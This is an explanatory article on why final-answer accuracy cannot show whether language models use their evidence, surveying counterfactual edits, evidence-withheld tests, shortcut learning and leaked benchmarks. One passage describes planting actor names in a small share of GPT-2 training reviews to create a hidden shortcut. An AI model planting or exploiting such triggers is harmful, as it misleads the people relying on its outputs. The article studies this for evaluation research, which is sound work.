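# Why final-answer accuracy can hide whether a model uses its evidence, and how sensitivity metrics expose the difference

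## What it means for a model to use its evidence

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often receive a question along with material that should answer it, called the model's *evidence*. For example, a lawyer may attach a contract and ask for the notice period, or a search tool may pass the model web pages along with a user's query. Developers usually grade such systems by *final-answer accuracy*, the share of test questions on which the model's last answer matches a reference answer. But a model that gives the correct notice period may have read it in the contract, or may have given the usual period for contracts of that kind, as it would have with nothing attached. Both answers count as correct, so final-answer accuracy doesn't show whether the model used the contract.

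### A claim and ten sentences

In fact-checking, for example, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) provides 185,445 short claims to check against Wikipedia. A system must label each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information. The human annotators who supplied the reference labels had to judge from the selected sentences alone, without using anything else they knew about the subject. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer did not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships.

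*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London". Suppose a model receives this claim with ten numbered sentences, and only Sentence 1 shows whether it is true. The model could reach the correct label, "supported", from Sentence 1 or from *prior knowledge*, which is what it can answer from its training alone. Many papers call this "parametric knowledge" because training stores it in the model's numerical parameters. Queen is a famous band, so a model trained on the web would hardly need Sentence 1 to label the claim correctly.

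A model may also rely on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer on the test data but is not the evidence the task is about. When Thorne and colleagues were building FEVER, most of their annotators had trouble negating a claim in any way more interesting than adding "not", so the team redesigned the writing interface to discourage it. Such negations are a likely source of shortcuts, because if false claims contain "not" more often than true ones do, a model can score well from the claim alone. Some similar cues remained in the dataset. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) cites earlier work in which a model without access to the evidence did unexpectedly well on FEVER.

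A model that returns one label from a fixed set, as here, is a *classifier*. The same model is a *generator* when it writes its answer in free text, such as a paragraph on where Queen started out. Changes are harder to see in a paragraph than in a label, since two paragraphs can share almost no words and mean the same thing. Deng and colleagues note that, for generators, researchers typically define grounding as agreement in meaning between the response and the sources it cites. This is a weaker property than dependence on the sources, because a paragraph written entirely from prior knowledge can still agree with them.

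FEVER's scoring requires systems to name the sentences that justify their label. Thorne and colleagues' baseline system chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but only 31.87% when the right evidence was also required. So for about 19 claims in every 100, the label was right but the cited sentences were not. Even a correct citation doesn't show that a model used the evidence, because the model can cite the right sentences and still base its label on prior knowledge.

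### Use as the difference that evidence makes

A model uses its evidence on a question if changing the decisive evidence would change its answer accordingly. This idea comes from a family of theories that define a cause as something we could change in order to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the need for it with a barometer. The barometer's reading predicts a storm because air pressure affects both, but setting the dial by hand doesn't change the weather.

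Evidence and answers can stand in the same relation as the barometer and the storm. The fact that Queen formed in London lies behind Sentence 1 and also behind the many pages about Queen in the training data. A model that ignores Sentence 1 will therefore still tend to agree with it. Write *E* for the evidence and *A* for the answer. Across many questions, such a model shows a dependence between the two:

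P(A | E = e) ≠ P(A).

The dependence disappears when an experimenter sets the evidence instead of merely observing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this difference with a "do" operator, and for the model that ignores its evidence

P(A | do(E = e)) = P(A).

For a model that uses its evidence, setting *E* to a version that supports another answer shifts probability towards that other answer.

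Schuster and colleagues did this with Wikipedia's revision history. One sentence about Toyota's Prius cars originally gave sales of 4.7 million units, and an editor later changed the figure to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that Prius sold less than 5 million units and the new one contradicts it, though the two are otherwise nearly identical. Where Wikipedia offered no such revision, annotators wrote one. For example, to test the claim that a president honoured Tom Hanks, a model can receive a fictional sentence that makes the claim false, so that the evidence conflicts with prior knowledge. A classifier that Schuster and colleagues trained on FEVER changed its verdict on only 56% of contrastive cases. With their own pairs added to the training data, it did so on 86%. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, a 2026 paper, takes 5,227 pairs from this dataset in which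 the correct label for a claim differs solely because a number in the evidence changed.

Deleting Sentence 1, the decisive sentence, should change the verdict on Queen to "not enough information". Deng and colleagues found that language models often keep the original verdict instead and cite either an unrelated sentence, such as Sentence 7, or nothing.

This definition needs two conditions. First, the evidence must be decisive, meaning that nothing else in the document settles the question. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one of FEVER's expert annotators found 34 additional sentences that would serve as evidence, most of them film listings. A careful fact-checker should not change its verdict when one of those is removed. Second, the change must be what philosophers call surgical, so that it affects the answer only through the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample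 is a drug trial in which patients recover because of the act of treatment, although the drug has no effect. Similarly, an edit that garbles a sentence fails this condition if the model's answer changes because of the garbling rather than the new fact.

### Behaviour and computation

This behavioural definition compares a model's inputs with its outputs and does not identify the computation in between. A model might work through the meaning of the Prius sentence, or it might extract two numbers and compare them, ignoring what they count. Either way, it would change its verdict when it should.

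Finding the relevant information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models to produce an explanation and a checkable claim. They also trained a simple classifier to recover the correct claim from the model's internal states, and its recovery rate reached 98.6% in an experiment on computer code. Yet for a sorting routine, the model gave the correct running time in its formal claim while its prose described a program that adds up a list. The training data had deliberately paired code with explanations of other code, which accounts for part of the mismatch, but the prose still did not reflect the correct information in the model's states.

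Intervening on a model's internal states gives better evidence about its computation. In an artificial task, Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced the states over one explanation with states from another. The final claim changed accordingly in 73–89% of cases for models trained to tie explanation and claim together, against 31% for a baseline. This works like the Prius test, but it changes the model's internal states instead of the document. *Evidence sensitivity* refers only to the test on the document. It is how far a model's answer changes, in the right direction, when someone changes or removes the decisive evidence.

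### Other things called sensitivity

In medicine, sensitivity is the true-positive rate, the share of people with a disease who test positive. A fact-checker that labelled every claim "refuted" would have perfect sensitivity to false claims in this sense, but no evidence sensitivity, because no document could change its output.

*Prompt sensitivity* is a fault: a model's answers, or its scores, change when someone rewords the prompt (the text the model receives) without changing what it asks. An early study in this area reported a striking correlation. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, tested six models that are now several generations old, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and two versions of Llama 2. For each test item they generated *n* altered versions, collected all *n* + 1 predictions, and computed

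s = 1 − f / (n + 1),

where *f* is the number of predictions that agree with the most common one. If eight of ten predictions agree, *s* is 0.2. Over five language-understanding tasks, the average accuracy and the average *s* of each combination of model and prompt had a correlation of −0.88. Accuracy was low where answers were unstable. The correlation weakened to −0.55 when the models always chose the most probable next word instead of sampling among several likely ones.

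A model should be sensitive to some changes in its input. The altered versions replaced parts of the input instead of only rewording it, so some may have changed the right answer, and the formula counts even a correct change of answer as instability. Lu and colleagues also tried prompts that gave away the answer. With one of these, the sensitivity of GPT-JT-6B fell to zero on a grammar task because its output no longer varied with the sentence it was supposed to judge.

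Later work suggests that models are less sensitive to prompt wording than they had appeared. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and traced much of the apparent instability to rigid scoring. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged whether each answer was right in substance, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models scored 97–99% on the American law-school admission test whether they received no instructions, an expert persona or a constrained format.

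The results in *Brittlebench* (2026) are less reassuring. Changes that preserve meaning lowered average performance by up to about 21%, and typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, by roughly 2%. The two studies may disagree partly because Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format around a question, whereas typing errors can make the question itself harder to process.

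A good model changes its verdict when a relevant fact in the evidence changes, and keeps it when only the wording does. Wikipedia revisions can test both behaviors. In one of Schuster and colleagues' examples, an editor replaces "stringent" with "drastic" in a sentence on China's quarantine measures, which should not change any verdicts. A factual edit, such as replacing 4.7 million with 5.264 million, should change some of them. Both tests are needed, because a program that always answers "supported" would pass the paraphrase test, and one that answers at random would often change its answer after a factual edit. To account for such random changes, experimenters also need to know how often answers change when nothing relevant has (the *noise floor*).

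*The resilience of sensitivity* (Becker and Black) describes a similar pair of conditions for knowledge, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. In his account, a belief tracks the truth if the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. Evidence sensitivity concerns the document rather than the facts, so a model that follows a wrong document can be sensitive to its evidence without tracking the truth.

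### Four cases

A model can give a right or wrong answer with or without using its evidence. Suppose the claim is that Prius sold more than 5 million units, and the reference answer is "supported", based on the newer sales figure.

| Final answer | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Used | The page has 5.264 million. The model answers "supported", and would have answered "refuted" had the page had 4.7 million. |
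| Right | Not used | The page has 5.264 million. The model answers "supported" from prior knowledge, and would have done so whatever the figure. |
| Wrong | Used | The search tool has fetched an old page with 4.7 million. The model answers "refuted", and would have answered "supported" from the new page. |
| Wrong | Not used | The page has 5.264 million. The model answers "refuted" from an outdated figure in its training data, and would have done so whatever the page had. |

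Final-answer accuracy counts a right answer the same way whether the model used the page or relied on prior knowledge, and a wrong answer the same way whether the model followed a stale page or disregarded a current one. An ordinary test shows each question with only one version of the evidence, so it can't show how the model would answer with a different version. Two models that are both right today can give different answers once sales fall under a new definition or an editor corrects the figure. The model that used the page can follow the correction, while the model that relied on prior knowledge will repeat its old answer. The two kinds of wrong answer also need different fixes. Errors from stale pages call for a better search tool, but a model that disregards a current page will keep making the same mistake however good the search becomes.

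## Why accuracy cannot show where an answer came from

If a model that uses its documents and a model that ignores them give the same answers, no analysis of their scores can distinguish them. Statisticians call this a failure of *identification*, where two explanations predict the same data, so the data can't show which is correct.

### Two models with identical answers

*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof that accuracy cannot show where an answer came from. The proof starts with a list of questions, each paired with one document, and a model that reads every document and answers correctly. A second model never sees a document and returns the first model's answer to each question. This is possible because each question has only one document, so the question alone determines the answer. The two models give the same answers on the whole list,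 and they can differ only if a question is paired with a different document.

The second model in the proof is a lookup table, but a real model can also answer correctly without using the document if its prior knowledge points to the same answer, as it does for the claim that Queen formed in London. Xu and colleagues state their result for training data, where it also means that rewarding correct answers on such a list rewards using the document and recalling the answer equally.

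Reading a model's working doesn't reliably show where its answer came from either. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, studied AI agents that write and run code to analyse biological data. They prove that for any record of an agent's steps and final answer, there are two possible agents that would produce the same record from the original data but respond differently if the data changed. A grader therefore can't tell which of the two produced it, even after reading the whole record.

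### One equation with three unknowns

Write *A* for final-answer accuracy and *u* for the share of answers that a model draws from the evidence. Let *e* be the accuracy of those answers and *s* the accuracy of the rest, which come from prior knowledge or shortcuts. Then

A = u·e + (1 − u)·s.

An ordinary test measures only *A*, so *u*, *e* and *s* remain unknown. An accuracy of 80% is consistent with a model with *u* = 1 and *e* = 0.8, a model with *u* = 0 and *s* = 0.8, and many mixtures, such as *u* = 0.5, *e* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.7.

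Someone who knew *e* and *s* could solve for the share:

u = (A − s) / (e − s).

Testers can estimate *s* by withholding the evidence, but the resulting estimate of *u* is fragile when *e* and *s* are close. With *e* = 0.82 and *s* = 0.78, an overall accuracy of 80% implies that the model drew half its answers from the evidence, while 81% implies three quarters. If *e* and *s* are equal, every value of *u* gives the same accuracy. This is a problem for strong models because they can answer more questions without the evidence, which brings *s* closer to *e*.

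Suppose three models each score 80% on 1,000 questions. The reading model takes every answer from the document but misreads the document on 200 questions. The remembering model takes every answer from prior knowledge and is wrong on 200. The mixed model, with the values given above, gets 450 answers right from documents and 350 from memory. Now suppose someone edits the decisive fact in every document so that a different answer becomes correct.

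| Model | Right on original documents | Right on edited documents, open answers | Right on edited documents, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Mixed | 800 | 450 | 600 |
| Remembering | 800 | 0 | 200 |

The reading model still misreads the same 200 documents and gets the others right. The remembering model repeats its 1,000 old answers. If the answers are open, such as sales figures, its 800 correct ones are now wrong, and its 200 errors stay wrong unless one happens to match a new figure. If there are only two labels, such as "supported" and "refuted", every old error becomes correct, so the remembering model scores 20% without reading anything.

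With open answers, the score on edited documents equals *u·e*, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly from the evidence. This score doesn't determine *u* and *e* separately. For example, the mixed model's two scores would also fit a model that used the evidence on 60% of questions, with 75% accuracy, and answered 87.5% of the rest correctly. But the product is usually what a user wants to know. The calculation assumes that editing a document doesn't change whether the model uses the evidence or its prior knowledge, but a real model may fall back on prior knowledge when an edited sentence looks implausible.

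Zhang and Li found a large gap between accuracy and use of evidence in agents running Anthropic's Claude models. The agents answered 18 questions about single-cell biology and were right 95% of the time. Their score fell to 41% when Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when they removed the decisive data and followed the data when they reversed it. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in every run but scored 31% on this stricter measure, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 was right in 87% of runs and scored 56%. Part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer after a removal without reporting that anything was missing, so the ranking of the two models deserves less weight than the overall drop.

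The equation also lumps together everything that isn't reading. About one in five of the agents' correct answers fitted a pattern of elimination. These answers stayed the same when the evidence for them was removed, apparently because the remaining data still ruled out the other options, but changed when the data were reversed. A similar share fitted a pattern of recall, staying the same after both changes.

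A single answer may also draw on both prior knowledge and the document. In a toy model from Xu and colleagues, prior knowledge adds *p* to the log-odds of the original answer and the document adds *v*, so the log-odds are *p* + *v*. If the document is edited to support the opposite answer, they become *p* − *v*. A model with *p* = 3 and *v* = 1 and a model with *p* = 1 and *v* = 3 both give the original answer a probability of 98% on the original document. After the edit, the first still gives it 88%, while the second gives it only 12%. Results on the original documents depend only on the sum of *p* and *v*, so they cannot show how much each source contributed.

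### Why a larger test of the same kind does not help

A larger test cannot distinguish the reading model from the remembering model by accuracy, because both have a true accuracy of 80%. More questions only make the estimate of that number more precise. The standard error of an 80% score is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 questions and about 0.13 with 100,000.

A small experiment by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, shows the same problem with images. They trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with this arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer followed the pattern, because it had learned to use the objects' position rather than their shape.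 Testing it on more images with the old arrangement would not have revealed this.

Asking the same question with a second document that supports a different answer can help show whether a model uses its evidence. A model that ignores the documents and always gives the same answer can be right on at most one of the two. Xu and colleagues show that with *K* documents, each supporting a different answer, such a model's accuracy is at most 1/*K*.

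Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, audited a system that works out what the columns in brain-imaging datasets mean. One column, for instance, held diagnosis codes with no record of whether 0 or 1 stood for schizophrenia. For the test, they made pairs of cases that differed in one decisive piece of evidence and gave credit only when both answers in a pair were correct. They included a deliberately extreme control, a "frozen-answer adversary" that stores its first answer and repeats it whatever the evidence. It had perfect accuracy on the original cases but earned no credit on any of the 58 pairs.

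The rule-based checker in their system earned credit on 55 of the 58 pairs. In the other three, it responded correctly to the changed evidence, but the scoring counted these as failures because its original answers were wrong. The adversary's result confirms that the paired test catches a system that ignores evidence. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues did not run their language models on the changed evidence, so their study does not show how often language models ignore evidence.

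### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues grouped many failures of this kind under the name *shortcut learning*. Their examples include an image classifier that failed to recognise cows on a beach because most cows in its training pictures stood on grass. Nobody had planted the grass cue; standard training favours any feature that separates the categories in the data, and grass separates cows from most other things. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that collecting much more data rarely removes such cues, because large datasets have systematic biases too.

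Some shortcuts come from the habits of the people who write the test items. The annotators who negated FEVER claims by adding "not" are one case, and Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple mathematical model of the general process. Suppose that the word "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative examples. Suppose also that an annotator who meets it in a negative example discards that example with probability *r* and draws another. Among the examples with "amazing" that end up in the dataset, the share that is positive is

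1 / (2 − r).

With no bias this is one half, and with *r* = 0.5 it is two thirds. Collecting more data from the same annotators leaves it at two thirds. Adding annotators helps if their habits differ, but not if the instructions or the wider culture give them all the same habit.

Gardner and colleagues looked for words associated with particular labels in SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Besides obvious cues such as "nobody", they found many common words with slight but statistically significant associations. They then fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. The probability it assigned to "contradiction" was 12.5 percentage points higher for words strongly associated with that label than for words with the weakest association.

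Answer frequencies are another source of correct answers, especially when a program generates the questions from templates. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2", as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. In CV-Bench, which includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42. A model can learn these regularities without seeing the test items, because training questions from the same templates share them. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 such questions, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it.

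A model can answer from memorised facts instead of the evidence even where the answers are well balanced. For example, it can give a good answer about the height of a refrigerator in a video from what it knows about refrigerators. Zhang and Li deleted the gene that identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, from a dataset and then asked an agent which gene identifies them. The agent noted that the gene, PECAM1, was missing from the data and answered PECAM1 anyway. The benchmark marked the answer fully correct. On ten tasks about genes, Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, which left the data intact but made most memorised facts useless. The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%, so the agents had already been able to analyse the data.

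Test items can also leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems from public repositories that many AI developers use for training. For each problem, a model must write a fix using a bug report and the surrounding code. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. In another task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't call for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

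A cue that is very rare in the training data can still have a large effect. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones, altering about 72 reviews, or 0.3% of the training set. The trained model labelled 84% of positive test reviews correctly with their original names, but only 54% when they contained the "negative" actor. For negative reviews with the "positive" actor, accuracy fell from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained an inserted name, the model misclassified every review whose inserted name was linked to the opposite label.

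Accuracy on misleading reviews fell by 4% even when names appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and each name matched its usual label only 80% of the time. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the exact figures may not carry over to them. An ordinary test would be a poor way to check, because its reviews would contain the names just as rarely and mostly beside the expected label, where the shortcut raises the score.

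### Whether shortcuts matter if deployment resembles the test

One may object that none of this matters in practice. If a model meets the same kinds of cases in use as in the test, a shortcut that works in the test will also work in use, and accuracy is what the user wants. Gardner and colleagues concede this for film reviews. Reviews containing "amazing" are usually positive, and exploiting this is useful for someone who just wants to sort them.

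A mathematical result also supports the objection. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse a linear model whose input has a part that determines the label, such as a boat, and a background that merely accompanies it, such as blue water. Penalising large coefficients usually improves the model's predictions on new data of the same kind. Bombari and Mondelli prove, for normally distributed data and a large enough sample, that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where the model relies on the background, and where a stronger penalty would increase that reliance. Tuning such a model for test accuracy alone therefore selects one that relies on the background.

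The benefit lasts only as long as boats keep appearing on blue water. Let *C* be the correlation between the model's output and the label that normally goes with the background, when the objects and backgrounds have been shuffled. On a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of 1, the model's squared error on shuffled images is at least

2 − 2√(1 − C²).

For *C* = 0.6 this is 0.4, however well the model did before.

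The objection thus depends on whether the cue will keep predicting the answer, which test scores cannot show. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, a reply to Gardner and colleagues, Eisenstein (2022) argues that only knowledge of the subject can answer this question. Suppose that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews in the data, as in "the pizza was amazing". The association with "pizza" could reverse in a town where customers dislike pizza, but "amazing" would probably still be praise almost anywhere. Gardner and colleagues treat both associations as spurious, which makes sense for a test of language understanding, but Eisenstein's distinction is more helpful for predicting failures in use.

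Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The test covered the hospitals that supplied the training data, but not the ones where the classifier would later be needed.

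Even when test cases perfectly represent real use, accuracy predicts only a model's average performance. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 contracts have a notice period of 30 days. A model that always answers "30 days" will be right 95% of the time in both testing and use, but wrong about every contract with a different notice period. A lawyer who attaches a contract does so because this one might be unusual. Average accuracy is enough for a task like estimating the overall mood of a thousand reviews, where each error does little harm and the setting is stable. It is much less adequate when the user needs to know what one particular document contains.

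When test items have leaked into a model's training data, accuracy on them can't show how well the model will perform in use, where it can't rely on remembered answers. If a developer asks it to repair a new bug, there is no published fix to remember. Similarly, an agent that analyses data in search of a discovery can't have seen the result in training, because nobody has found it yet.

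## Testing a model with the evidence withheld

The simplest way to find out whether a model needs its evidence is to withhold it. A tester asks the same questions without the document or image and scores the answers as usual. The resulting accuracy is the model's *blind score*. If a model scores 80% with documents and 78% without them, the documents raise its score by only two points.

### Reading a blind score

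A blind score is hard to interpret without the *chance level*, the score a program could get without looking at the individual questions. On a test with four equally common answers, the chance level is 25%. It is higher if one answer is more common than the others. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) examined ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. In one of them, a program that always gives the more common of two labels scores 85%. A model with a blind score of 85% on that dataset may have learned only which label is more common.

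Prior knowledge and shortcuts account for the gap between chance and the blind score, and the evidence accounts for any further gain in the full score. The SNLI dataset tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. To build it, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three sentences for each: one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. The model receives a caption and one of these sentences, called the hypothesis, and has to classify the hypothesis as one of the three kinds. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of them correctly, against a chance level of 34.3%. The best of three models that also read the captions scored 86.5%. The hypotheses alone therefore raised accuracy about 33 points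 above chance, and the captions added about 20 more.

That comparison is a little loose because the model with the captions was also more powerful. Comparing the same model with and without the evidence is better, and the fact-checking dataset *FEVER* allows this because a model can receive each claim with or without its Wikipedia evidence. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the language model RoBERTa reached 61.50% when trained on the claims alone and 88.93% when trained on the claims with evidence.

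In these studies, researchers trained a new classifier on the reduced input so that it could learn whatever cues remained. The result mainly reflects the dataset. Testers of current language models usually test an already trained model by leaving the evidence out of the prompt. The blind score then also depends on the model, because a model that knows more facts will answer more questions without the evidence.

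### Tests that half the input could solve

Gururangan and colleagues traced the cues in SNLI to the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, many workers negated something or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. Mentions of cats were also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged such habits. They gave "animals outdoors" as an example of what must be true if two dogs are running through a field, and both words became signs of a sentence that must be true.

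The team then split the test into items the blind classifier had got right and items it had got wrong. The best full model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. But the blind classifier scored zero on the second group by construction, so the full model's 72.7% also suggests that it made considerable use of the captions.

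Poliak and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only model beat chance on six of their ten datasets. On one of them it scored 86.6%, while the best published system that read both sentences scored 80.6%. A typical hypothesis in that dataset is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and a reader can guess that judges are aware of what they dismiss. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such background knowledge may be part of understanding language, unlike using statistical quirks of a dataset, but a hypothesis-only score includes the gains from both.

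The problem remains when language models write the sentences. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on such sentences. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI, so the language models may share writing habits.

A tester can withhold either the passage or the question from a reading test. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did both without changing the models. They destroyed the information in the question by assigning questions at random, and the information in the passage by filling it with gibberish that contained the candidate answers in random places.

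| Test | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Who-did-What (names in news stories) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN news stories | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (word-overlap score) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

The Children's Book Test removes a word from a sentence and supplies the 20 sentences before it as the passage. For verbs and prepositions, the model did slightly better without a real passage than with one, presumably because the grammar of the sentence narrows the choice. The CNN test replaces names with arbitrary codes, so the model can't use remembered facts about people. This may be why its blind scores are so much lower than those of Who-did-What, which keeps the names.

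SQuAD looks best of all, and Kaushik and Lipton credited its format, in which the model must select its answer from the passage. However, such a model cannot give an answer that is missing from the passage, even one it learned in training. A chatbot can write any answer, so it could score much higher on the same questions without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that every new reading test come with question-only and passage-only scores. They suspected that authors left such scores out because a dataset that looks easy is harder to publish.

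Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained the language model BERT on FEVER claims alone (*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, 2019). It reached 61.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%, and was only about 8 points behind the leading system that read the evidence. One cue was the phrase "did not", since 83% of the training claims containing it were labeled "refuted".

BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so it might have judged the claims using facts stored from that training. To check this, the team trained a smaller network twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. With the random ones, its score without the evidence fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so most of the score came from the wording of the claims. Current language models store far more facts, so the balance between stored facts and wording could be quite different for them.

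Schuster and colleagues also built a test on which seeing the claims alone doesn't help. For example, one claim says Tim Roth is an English actor and another says he is an American actor. Each claim is paired with two evidence sentences, one for each nationality. One sentence supports the claim and the other refutes it, so a model that sees only the claims scores exactly 50%. The leading system scored 58.7% on this test, compared with 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims.

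A fact-checker can also do well without the claim. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, used claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. The evidence for each claim was the text of its top ten Google results, excluding any from the site that had checked it. On PolitiFact's six labels, BERT scored 0.282 with the claim alone, 0.292 with the claim and evidence, and 0.359 with the evidence alone. (The measure is macro F1, which averages performance over the labels and is 1 for a perfect system.) The search results for false claims differ in some way from those for true ones. A system that relies on this difference will fail if the search engine changes, and it can't give different verdicts on "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" if a search returns the same pages for both.

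When Hansen and colleagues removed the search results one by one from the input of the BERT model that received both claim and evidence, its performance barely fell. This model made little use of the evidence, even though the version given only the evidence had outperformed all the others. A partial-input score therefore shows how well a model can do with part of the input, but not which part a model relies on when it has the whole input.

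### Image questions without images

Current models can answer many questions about images they never receive. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six image and video understanding benchmarks, leaving out the images without telling the models. For each model and benchmark, they computed a "mirage score", the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. On average, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

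These ratios look worse than they are because they include what a model would get by chance. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them, getting about 50%, would have a mirage score of 71%.

The same correction for guessing matters for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with four options each. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of its 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without images and scored 76.0% with them. Asadi and colleagues stress that accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding images in every case, which here means 47.9 points against 28.1. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing reduces the accuracy without images to 22.9 points, less than the gain from images. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose designers had already filtered out questions that text-only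 models could solve.

The wording of the prompt changes a model's score when the image is withheld. Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and added the instruction "Take your best guess based on your knowledge". Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. In MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. They suggest that a model answering as if it had the image draws on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. They acknowledge that this is an inference from the scores, and the added instruction may have affected the answers in other ways. Asking for a guess can therefore make a benchmark look harder to answer without images than it is.

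Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy, which suggests the model had learned something about these benchmarks in training. The main blind tests of the medical benchmarks and MMMU-Pro included the benchmark's name in the prompt.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA. On held-out questions, this "super-guesser" outperformed all the leading image models it was compared with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The result shows how well a model can do on the benchmark using only the text, but it is weaker evidence about the image models, which had not trained on those questions in the same way.

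#### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a given set of models on an existing benchmark:

1. Run every model on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training data, and remove the questions that it gets right too.
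4. Test all the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

They applied the filter, without the optional step, to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models. It removed 77% of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, leaving 240. It also removed about three quarters of MMMU-Pro and of the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full MicroVQA benchmark to 15.4% on the remaining questions. On MMMU-Pro, it fell from 76.0% to 67.1%.

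B-Clean removes lucky guesses along with compromised questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one of them would be right on

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the questions. The filter would therefore discard about half of a five-option benchmark even if its questions gave nothing away.

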